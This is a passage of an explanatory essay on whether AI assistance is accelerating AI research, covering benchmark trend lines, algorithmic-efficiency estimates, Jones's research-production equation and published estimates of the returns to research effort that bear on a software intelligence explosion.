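If a trend line left out AI's effect on its own progress, new models could land above it, but other causes could also put them there. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, discussed an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos, that had also beaten the trend. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and may have caught up. It may also have made one unusually large jump in training compute that it couldn't keep repeating; Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. Or AI models may have been picking up general skills that help with long tasks of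 every kind. Todd also considered whether AI was making Anthropic's researchers three times as productive, and thought it wasn't.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at each company separately in a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and because OpenAI then led the field, the industry's pace rose with it. Anthropic's models showed no change in 2024 but roughly doubled their pace in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, so neither is moving at four times its old pace. Nobody credits AI assistance for OpenAI's change, since coding agents in 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's change may therefore just reflect that it adopted large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did.

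This alternative is serious and testable. A new training method should produce one bend followed by a new straight line, while strengthening feedback should keep bending the curve upward. A few months of scattered scores aren't yet enough to tell the two apart. METR had access to internal data and concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI help probably explains most of Anthropic's recent speed-up, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

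The answer also depends on the measure. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The ECI showed no comparable acceleration, so someone extending the loss curve would see a much sharper break than someone extending the ECI.

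### The inputs behind the line

A trend line plotted against time doesn't show the inputs that produced it. AI companies improve their models by using more computing power for training and by finding ways to get more from the same amount. The latter takes researchers, who need computing power for experiments. The public figures for these inputs vary a lot in quality.

| Input | Growth per year | Basis |
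|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold | about 2.5× | worldwide quarterly sales since 2024 |
| Compute in the largest training runs | little growth in one recent year | Epoch AI's judgement |
| Research staff | unknown, perhaps 1.4× or more | growth in the number of AI papers |
| Experiments | unknown | companies rarely publish this |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 10×, plausibly 2× to 50× | Epoch AI's best guess |

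The chip figure comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The best available stand-in for a staff figure is a remark by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the output of AI papers doubles in under two years. The forecasting group AI Futures Project quotes their remark in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. But papers are a poor proxy for researchers at the few companies that build the best models. Cunningham and colleagues list these companies' split of spending between people, data and computing power among the biggest unknowns in the subject.

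Estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues note that the computing power needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds a sixfold yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16-fold to 60-fold yearly fall, but it measures the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. Later models can train on the outputs of a stronger model, which makes catching up much easier than reaching that level first.

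The 10-fold estimate comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which acknowledges that the evidence is weak. At that pace, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two designs don't look that different. Better training data probably explains much of the gain. The article also acknowledges that an earlier paper by the same author assumed all companies had equally efficient software at any given time. Allowing for differences between companies might reduce the growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

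Treating efficiency as a function of the date is a static assumption that matters, because some improvements save more computing power the more a developer uses. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. In experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 operations of training and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that trend continues to about 10^23 operations, the advantage exceeds 20,000 times. The paper attributes 91 percent of the total improvement in efficiency to the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of data, both of which depend on scale.

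If that is right, some of the measured improvement in algorithms comes from more computing power, and efficiency would improve more slowly if training runs stopped growing. But the researchers ran experiments only up to 10^18 operations and extrapolated the other five orders of magnitude. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the point in principle but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time.

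### Kaplan's account of how much came from algorithms

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), published by Anthropic on 4 December 2026, provides unusually direct evidence on this question. It reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since 2023. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was writing about which measure companies should use if they agree to slow down.

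As 机器之心 reports, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, so a model's loss is now a much better guide to its ability than its total training compute. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding that figure in a single run.

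Kaplan did not give a percentage for algorithms, and "most" allows exceptions. A reply in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the statement would still be true if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more. These two include the models that beat the trend.

The published scores show that a lot of progress happens after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149. The difference came mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. Reinforcement learning also uses computing power, so not all of this gain counts as better algorithms.

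Kaplan also said that computing power remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. This is consistent with his claim about algorithms, since a training run can stay the same size while the company uses far more chips to work out how to do it. The size of the final run can therefore understate the importance of computing power, because more of it may now be used at an earlier stage of the work.

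IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish thinks progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

### What happens to the line when an input changes

If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year and training compute grows 2.5-fold, a developer's effective computing power grows 15-fold a year. If ECI points track the logarithm of effective computing power, then as a rough estimate, algorithms account for about 9.3 of the 14 points a year and training compute for about 4.7.

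| Change | ECI points per year |
|---|---|
| Both inputs keep growing | 14 |
| Training compute stops growing | 9.3 |
| The same, and half of algorithmic progress had depended on larger runs | 4.6 |
| AI doubles the speed of algorithmic progress | 23.3 |

The last figure is close to the pace of Anthropic's models between June and November 2026, but those five months of data fit the other explanations just as well.

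The calculation is itself partly static, because it assumes efficiency grows sixfold every year regardless of how much research people do. Cunningham and colleagues point out that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. If AI is similar and companies stopped adding staff and experiments, the gains would shrink over time. For example, if p = 0.5 in the growth equation (a value chosen only for illustration) and the starting pace is equivalent to sixfold a year, then with research effort frozen, efficiency would improve 3.6-fold in the first year and 2.2-fold in the second.

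Extending a straight ECI line already assumes that research effort keeps growing, and some of the recent growth came from AI. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that, since coding agents arrived, each extra ECI point has come with about 9 percent more productivity in AI research. In their model, self-sustaining acceleration needs a gain of at least 15 percent per point, and the gain has been rising. By these estimates, an extended line includes some feedback from AI but leaves out any further increase in it, which would determine whether the line bends.

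### The AI Futures Project's models

The AI Futures Project goes beyond extending a trend line by forecasting separately when a loop of AI self-improvement will start and how fast AI will progress afterwards. Its researchers became known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group expects the loop to begin within 2 to 10 years.

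The AI Futures Project has a good argument that sceptics' forecasts can be static too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow progress in areas where mistakes have serious consequences, and cite self-driving cars, which took over two decades of driving, collecting data and improving. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, and that cars took so long because the AI of the time needed a huge amount of data to learn anything. The group sees no reason to assume this will stay the same while other AI skills improve. Anyone who forecasts from the old pace is therefore assuming that AI won't learn from less data, though the argument doesn't prove that it will.

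The original *AI 2027* forecast for when AI would outperform the best human programmers included an extrapolation of METR's time horizon trend. In many of its simulations, the horizon grew faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before. The model also sped up progress as AI began to help with research.

The 10 percent rule corresponds to p of about 1.15 in the growth equation. If the first doubling takes six months, the horizon becomes infinite after five years. Under ordinary exponential growth, it would double only ten times in those five years.

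In a long critique in June 2025, the blogger titotal argued that the forecasters had little evidence for this curve, that it fitted past data poorly, and that the forecast date hardly depended on how capable AI was at the start. The arithmetic supports the last complaint. With a first doubling of six months, the curve reaches a target a thousand times beyond today's horizon in 39 months. If today's horizon were a thousand times shorter, about ten seconds instead of three hours, the curve would reach the same target in 53 months, only 14 months later, while an ordinary exponential would need an extra five years.

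Eli Lifland, who led the forecast, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but kept faster-than-exponential growth as a serious possibility. One argument for such growth does not depend on feedback. Because the time horizon measures the length of tasks AI can do, an AI that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon. If AI ever gets that good, the horizon has to reach infinity, even if AI itself improves at a steady pace.

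That argument helps settle whether the model counted the same effect twice. If the horizon curves upward because of how the scale works, a forecaster can legitimately add a separate boost from AI research. If the evidence for the curve is that recent doublings have been faster, and they were faster partly because AI was already helping researchers, the curve already includes the boost. The error could be large. Suppose the 10 percent curve reaches infinity after 60 months, and a forecaster doubles the speed of progress from month 24. That moves the date to month 42. If the curve already included all of that help, the forecast is 18 months too early.

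In December 2025 the group published a new model that separates these effects more clearly. In this model, AI help speeds up the growth of effective computing power, and the time horizon depends on that computing power instead of on the date, though it can still curve upward. The separation is incomplete because anyone fitting the model to past data still has to decide how much of the past growth came from AI help. In the new model, full automation of coding arrives roughly three years later than in the old one, mainly because the forecasters now expected less help from AI in the years before then.

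## How AI feeds back into AI research, and how this differs from population growth

Good assumed that a better designer would build a better machine, but he never said how much better. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) made the size of the improvement an explicit premise. Suppose people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves. Suppose also that a 10 percent increase in a designer's intelligence makes the best machine it can design 10 percent more intelligent. Each machine then improves on its maker by 10 percent, and after 49 rounds AI is 100 times as intelligent as people. Chalmers uses a multiple like this to represent superintelligence, meaning AI as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

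Chalmers calls the premise the proportionality thesis, which amounts to an elasticity of at least 1 between a designer's intelligence and the intelligence of what it can design. With an elasticity of one half, the gains roughly halve each round and the process levels off. The thesis only has to hold for one type of AI, for as many rounds as superintelligence requires. It doesn't specify how long a round takes, so if every round takes a year, gains of 10 percent per round are ordinary exponential growth.

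Chalmers offers little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He compares Alan Turing, a pioneer of computing, with an average person, and suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability led to "the difference between a computer and nothing of importance". In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he wrote that the prospects for a singularity may depend largely on the thesis, and regretted that none of the 26 commentaries on his article had focused on it.

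In the same reply, Chalmers reports a good parody suggested by a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher" surpasses every existing teacher at every teaching activity, and teaching teachers is a teaching activity, so there ought to be a teaching explosion. Chalmers thinks the gains would probably shrink because human brains can only learn so much. He also thinks a defender of Good could say AI design is different. That may be true, but the defender would still need a reason why gains in AI design would last, and there is none in Good's wording.

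### Yudkowsky on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the problem as one of investment and asks how much intelligence an AI gets back when it uses its intelligence to improve AI. He compares this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. The outcome depended on how many new neutrons each neutron produced. While that number was below 1, the neutron level rose and then flattened out each time the team pulled a control rod out a little further. When Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches, the number reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

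Fermi predicted the climb because he understood uranium and neutrons. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier plateaus would have expected another. Yudkowsky thought nobody understood how AI improves well enough to make a similar calculation, and his paper mostly sets out what someone would have to find out.

The returns on AI improving itself could be very poor. Suppose each extra unit of performance takes ten times as much work as the last. Then 1,000 units of work yield 3 units of performance, and putting those 3 back into the work raises the total to only 3.001. Yudkowsky expects much better returns, mainly because an AI could improve the intelligence that does the inventing, which people have never been able to do. Brains of the same basic design produced farming, science and computers. People used the gains to make tools and further discoveries, but they couldn't give themselves bigger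 brains or faster neurons.

He also argues from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently didn't get drastically harder to produce. He admits this is very oversimplified. It is also evidence about natural selection, and the difficulty of making further improvements may change at a quite different rate for engineers working on software.

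Kurzweil's chart extended the historical trend in computing power past the point where a $1,000 computer is a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky asked him in person why chips would still improve at the pace human engineers had set once minds that powerful could design them. Kurzweil, answering on the spot, said that superintelligence was what would keep the trend going. He seemed to suggest that chips would get harder to improve at the same rate as their designers got better. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match, and he discusses the exchange as an instance of the Lucas critique.

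### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect such growth to last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim, though he does not argue that it is impossible. He thinks people should give it a low probability until its defenders produce correspondingly strong evidence.

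The Turing example doesn't meet that standard. It covers a single moment, and a very favourable one, because the easiest discoveries in computing had not yet been made. It also treats design ability as a measure of intelligence, though many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

Thorstad's most damaging point is that Turing's machines had no evident ability to design anything, so the example contains no second round. Machines with some design ability now exist. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI writes most of the code inside the companies that build it. This supplies the ability that Turing's example lacked, but it doesn't show that the gains stay proportionate.

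Thorstad's main positive reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the fish near the surface are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty new drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't change this, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever is working on them. Thorstad warns that even a slow decline in productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

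He also cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the chess and Go result depends on the scale. The usual ratings are logarithms of a player's strength, measured by the odds of winning, so a linear gain in rating is exponential growth in those odds. This reply doesn't obviously apply to weather forecasts, which aren't measured on that kind of logarithmic scale.

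In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) answer Thorstad partly by separating a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety.

The best reply, though, is that a more efficient AI creates more AI researchers, because the same chips can run more copies. A new drug doesn't create more drug researchers, so falling productivity per researcher slows that field unless somebody pays for more of them. In AI, difficulty compounds from round to round, as Thorstad says, but so does the workforce. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares these two effects. The drug figures show that ideas get harder to find, but not which effect is stronger in AI.

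### The equation for the software loop

The economist Charles Jones published an equation in 1995 that includes both forces:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

Here A stands for the efficiency of AI software, though Jones used it for an economy's technology. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how much adding researchers in parallel speeds up progress. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives a percentage growth rate of δL^λ/A^β, so with a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as A rises. If β is 0.5, the rate halves every time A quadruples.

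Growth stays constant only if L^λ rises in step with A^β, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as L. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Jones's account, a growing population supplies the extra researchers, so technology grows steadily.

AI changes where L comes from. Once AI can do all of the research, the amount of research labour is the computing power that runs it, C, multiplied by its efficiency:

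L = CA

If efficiency doubles, the same chips do twice as much research. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β) = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

With C constant, this is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, where k = δC^λ and

p = 1 + λ − β

So p is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when r is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the speed of research, in percentage terms, by 2^λ because it adds labour, and divides it by 2^β because further progress is harder. Growth accelerates if the first effect is larger.

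The table shows how long efficiency takes to double ten times, a 1,024-fold increase. In every row, efficiency starts out doubling about every eight months (k = 1 per year). The values of λ and β are only illustrative.

| λ | β | r | p | Years with labour held fixed | Years with labour growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 37.5 | 3.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 105 | 6.9 |
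| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.7 | 568 | 23 |

Holding labour fixed is a static analysis, and in the first row it makes the forecast ten times too slow. Even in the last row, where there is no singularity and growth keeps slowing down, the feedback cuts the time from 568 years to 23. An argument that r is below 1 therefore counts against an explosion, but AI could still speed up its own progress a great deal.

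The first two rows have the same r, but the model reaches infinity after five years in one and ten years in the other. This is because p also equals 1 + β(r − 1), so it depends on β as well as r. A forecaster who knows only r can tell whether growth accelerates, but not how sharply.

The third row is Kurzweil's answer to Yudkowsky. Growth stays exactly exponential only if research gets harder at the same rate as the number of researchers grows. That could happen, but the equation gives no reason to expect λ and β to be equal.

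### What the equation holds fixed

Research labour is the only input in the model that responds to improvements in AI. The model therefore includes AI's effect on its own progress, at least through labour. Computing power, λ and β stay constant. The model also assumes that AI does all the research and that each improvement is used immediately. Forethought calls the result a software intelligence explosion because better software alone drives it.

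Fixing λ and β assumes that feedback strength stays constant. The same assumption misled von Foerster's group, whose population forecast Thorstad cites as a warning. Whether the equation reaches infinity depends on how research behaves at every level of efficiency, including levels nobody has observed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out. A measured r above 1 is still some evidence for acceleration, and one below 1 is some evidence against it.

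Lucas's warning applies here too, since any value of λ or β estimated from past research mostly describes human researchers. Thorstad grants that productivity is falling partly because human scientists need longer and longer to learn what their predecessors found, and that AI handles large stocks of knowledge very well. But he thinks the larger cause, the shortage of easy discoveries, would remain. So β may be somewhat lower for AI than for people, but λ may be lower too if copies of one AI duplicate each other's work more than different people do.

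### AI researchers compared with people

In Kremer's loop, new ideas increased food production, more food supported more people, and more people produced more ideas. The software loop works in a similar way but has fewer steps, and the differences mostly come from how new researchers are created.

Developers can train an AI once and then copy everything it has learned, while each new person has to be raised and educated from scratch, which takes about two decades. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at roughly today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands these companies now employ. At the current pace of efficiency gains, the automated workforce would then grow another 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seventy years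 to grow that much, and a population doubling every 25 years would take 166 years.

This strengthens the recursion more than anything else on the list, but it does so by making the feedback faster. In Kremer's model, a 1 percent improvement in technology supported about 3 percent more people, while a 1 percent gain in AI software efficiency supports only 1 percent more AI researchers. The two measures of technology aren't really comparable, so this doesn't make the population loop stronger, but it does mean that AI's advantage doesn't come from an unusually large response to each improvement.

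The population loop weakened when richer parents chose to have fewer children. The software loop has no such step, because a gain in efficiency directly provides more research labour, without anyone having to earn or spend more money. This difference also strengthens the recursion.

But people still decide how to use the chips. A company might use them to serve customers rather than do research, or a government might restrict the research. Chalmers separates the capacity to build a better successor from the motivation to do it, and he thinks a lack of motivation is most likely to prevent a singularity. Population growth is a good precedent, since people in rich countries could have kept having large families but didn't want to. If AI products become very profitable, the chips that run AI researchers will also become more valuable for other uses. The equation can't represent this because C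 is a constant.

In Kremer's model, the population grows but people don't become smarter. AI researchers could become better and faster as well as more numerous. Yudkowsky notes that humans have roughly four times as much cortex as chimpanzees and seem to get far more than four times as much out of it. Speed alone could also make a large difference. In his reply to critics, Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Such improvements would strengthen the feedback loop, but the equation leaves them out.

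In Kremer's model, twice as many people have twice as many ideas, which holds only if they think largely independently. If each researcher has a 1 percent chance of seeing the solution to a problem, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of a hundred independent researchers sees it. For a hundred copies of an AI that think exactly alike, the chance is still 1 percent, because they all have the same blind spots.

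*Rebooting the singularity* assumes that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective computing power. A commenter on its announcement objected that identical copies aren't like new hires. A co-author replied by imagining copies of Ava, a talented researcher at a top company. Every copy would be as good as Ava, the co-author argued, while a company that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker candidates. The copies could also retrain and come up with different ideas. The commenter agreed that a few copies would be nearly as useful as Ava, but thought that a company made up entirely of Avas would be a "literal groupthink factory".

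Both seem right at different scales. Ten Avas probably beat ten average hires, but the loop needs millions of researchers, and at that scale shared mistakes matter much more. This weakens the recursion and can change whether growth accelerates. If doubling efficiency added only 50 percent to useful research labour, r would have to exceed about 1.7, instead of 1, for growth to accelerate.

Researchers can also become more productive as their numbers grow, because they learn from one another's work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers a case where each researcher's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers. Growth then outpaces every exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. The paper treats this as a narrow possibility, since even slight duplication of work or rising difficulty would end it.

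In Kremer's model of population growth, the amount of land is fixed, and better technology lets the same land feed more people. In the software loop, chips take the place of land. The comparison fails because AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to conduct experiments, so a company that uses more chips to run them has fewer left for testing their ideas. Human thinking doesn't use up laboratory capacity, even as the population grows. If the stock of chips is fixed, this competition weakens AI's feedback into its own progress. However, companies can buy more chips, while the world's supply of land is nearly fixed.

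### More researchers or better ones

Because A measures efficiency, the equation describes a growing number of AI researchers of the same ability. It leaves out labour that goes into making AI more intelligent, so the result is only a lower bound.

The bound applies to progress in AI research, and the model may not be much use for predicting other abilities. Much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks where a computer can check the answer. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that even unlimited computing power might not make today's kinds of AI good at work that has no clear score.

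Chalmers had anticipated this problem. He restated his argument without the word "intelligence", applying it to any ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming. An explosion in programming ability would cause other abilities to explode only if they depended on it closely enough. He suspected that many do, at least indirectly, because a very good designer could build specialised systems for other work. But he considered it an open question, and the answer may differ between abilities. Drug research, for example, relies on trials that can take years regardless of the number of AI researchers, while a program can be tested in seconds.

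## Measuring whether research gains outrun rising difficulty

In the software loop, AI progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. Nobody can observe r directly, but under one condition it equals the ratio of two growth rates that people can try to measure.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

In Jones's equation, efficiency grows at a percentage rate of δL^λ/A^β. Suppose that rate has been roughly constant for years, which economists call a balanced or steady path. Then L^λ and A^β must have grown equally fast, so λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Rearranging gives

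r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

The easiest way to calculate r is to count doublings. If efficiency triples in a year, it doubles 1.58 times. If research effort grows 2.5-fold in that year, it doubles 1.32 times, and r is 1.58/1.32, or about 1.2. If effort grows 3.3-fold instead, it doubles 1.72 times, and r is about 0.9. A modest difference in estimates of how fast effort has grown therefore determines whether the model predicts an explosion.

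Both figures for effort are plausible. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's AI computing capacity about 3.3-fold. Estimates of efficiency growth differ even more, from 1.5-fold a year for small training runs to threefold for pretraining and tenfold for all AI software together.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | r if effort grows 2-fold | r if effort grows 2.5-fold | r if effort grows 3.3-fold |
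|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

Research effort includes both people and chips, so a forecaster has to combine their growth rates. The usual method weights each input by its share of spending, which makes sense if companies divide their budgets well. Cunningham and colleagues don't know the shares. They use threefold growth for both research effort and efficiency, which puts r at exactly 1.

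### Research productivity in the wider economy

Outside software, r looks much lower. The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared research effort with its results. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports their value of r for the whole US economy as about 0.32, which means research effort has to rise almost ninefold to double productivity. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis, it got about 0.25, which means a 16-fold rise.

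If AI research resembled the rest of the economy, the software loop would fade quickly. Even this comparison may overstate the loop's strength. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom's group measured research effort in money, which pays for equipment as well as people. The software loop increases only labour, and r for labour alone would be lower.

But these numbers measure different kinds of doubling. Doubling an entire economy's productivity is a huge achievement, while AI developers have been halving the computing power they need for a given result about once a year or faster. Computing power is the more relevant unit for the feedback loop because it limits how many AI researchers a company can run. The low figure for the economy is therefore only weak evidence about r in software.

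Bloom's group also had trouble matching research to results. They considered studying the falling price of light, but electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to it, and they "simply did not know how to construct a research series" that covered everything. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, quote this passage at length because they had the same problem with software.

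### Chess engines and other software

The best software data come from Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers and developers have improved for over a decade. Its developers estimate how many rating points each change adds. Erdil and colleagues used those points to calculate how much less computing time the new version needs to play as well as the old one. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes.

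This gave an r of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The 95 percent range is roughly 0.54 to 1.12, so chess probably falls short of the threshold but might not. The result depends heavily on the conversion to computing time, which can turn steady gains in rating points into exponential growth. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing the measure for which exponential growth in effort eventually produces exponential growth in results. This rule is sensible, but it means the equation partly determines the data used to test it.

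Stockfish also improved suddenly in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. Erdil and colleagues allow for random jumps in their models, but nobody who fitted a smooth curve to the earlier years would have predicted this jump.

Epoch AI also looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning, programs that solve logic problems, and programs that optimise under constraints. Its median estimate of r was above 1 in all four fields, though none of the results was statistically significant. It had only one average growth rate for each field, so it combined that rate with broad initial assumptions about the parameters. Epoch AI puts more weight on chess because the data are much better.

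The answer also depends on who counts as a researcher. For a chess engine, one could count the people working on the leading engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. A new field starts small, so the narrow count usually grows much faster. If efficiency triples every year, a count that doubles every year gives an r of 1.6, while a broader count that grows by half gives 2.7.

Ideally, the data would show which measure of research effort is right. Erdil and colleagues propose a minimal test of whether a measure predicts progress better than assuming that effort has no effect. In many cases, none of the available measures passes. Research effort presumably matters, but data that can't detect its effect can't measure the strength of that effect very well either.

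### A tenfold faster pace in 17 months

More recent estimates cover the fields closest to today's AI. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) measured research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by the number of published papers. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. Only the 90 percent interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1. The other two intervals include 1, and one of them runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

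Chan and colleagues use these results to estimate how fast AI could progress if it did all AI research. Their averages across the three fields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference, 0.39, means that each doubling of efficiency makes progress about 1.31 times as fast, so every doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with recent progress. The first nine doublings would then take about 17 months, by which time progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

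The arithmetic is right, but it relies on separate estimates of λ and β, which are even less certain than r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because λ is normally at most 1. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They hope that the ratio is more reliable than λ and β individually, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β.

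Lowering λ while keeping r the same slows the acceleration. Progress reaches the tenfold pace after about 23 months with λ = 1 and after 44 months with λ = 0.5. A slower starting pace also delays it. If efficiency triples every year, the first doubling takes 7.6 months instead of 4.5, and reaching the tenfold pace takes about 29 months even with the original λ.

On the other hand, Chan and colleagues assume that progress starts at today's pace. A company that suddenly had the equivalent of millions of automated researchers would presumably speed up at once, before the feedback loop had made any of them more efficient. Their figure of 17 months could therefore also be too long, and it is best treated as one illustration of what an r of about 1.4 could mean.

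### What the past growth rates mix together

Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort on language models by OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022, instead of by papers. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing power about 3.7-fold, with computing power making up about two thirds of the cost. With efficiency growing threefold a year, these figures give an r of about 0.96, half the estimate from papers.

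Neither measure is clearly better. Counting papers misses the engineers who train models and never publish, while counting one company's staff leaves out what it learned from others. For example, the Transformer relies on "residual connections", shortcuts between the layers of a network, which came largely from computer vision. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r.

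A bigger problem is that staff, computing power and software all improved together. If larger training runs made some of the software gains possible, as seems to have happened with the Transformer, a forecaster who credits those gains to research will overestimate r. Chan and colleagues accept that r would be lower if computing power stopped growing. Ho and Whitfill calculate that all of their estimates could fall by about two thirds, to below 1, if AI labour grew while computing power for experiments stayed fixed.

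Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals T × A, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms, but A can't usefully exceed T. Suppose T is fixed at 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 makes AI ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect unless T also increases. An r measured while A was below 100 therefore couldn't be used to predict progress beyond that point.

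They also suggest this might be too pessimistic, because researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale as a result of expecting more computing power every year. If researchers expected a fixed amount, they might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academics already do to some extent. This is close to Lucas's original argument, because the measured relation depends on what people expect. Static analysis could therefore make the estimate too high or too low.

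The simple ratio also works only when growth rates are steady. Suppose effort has been growing 2.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, so that r is 1.2. If companies suddenly increase the growth in effort to fivefold a year, efficiency will at first keep growing at nearly the old rate. The ratio will then drop to 0.68, even though research is no less productive, because progress hasn't had time to catch up. This lag is a good reason not to calculate r from the last few months of data, now that companies are rapidly putting more AI agents to work on research.

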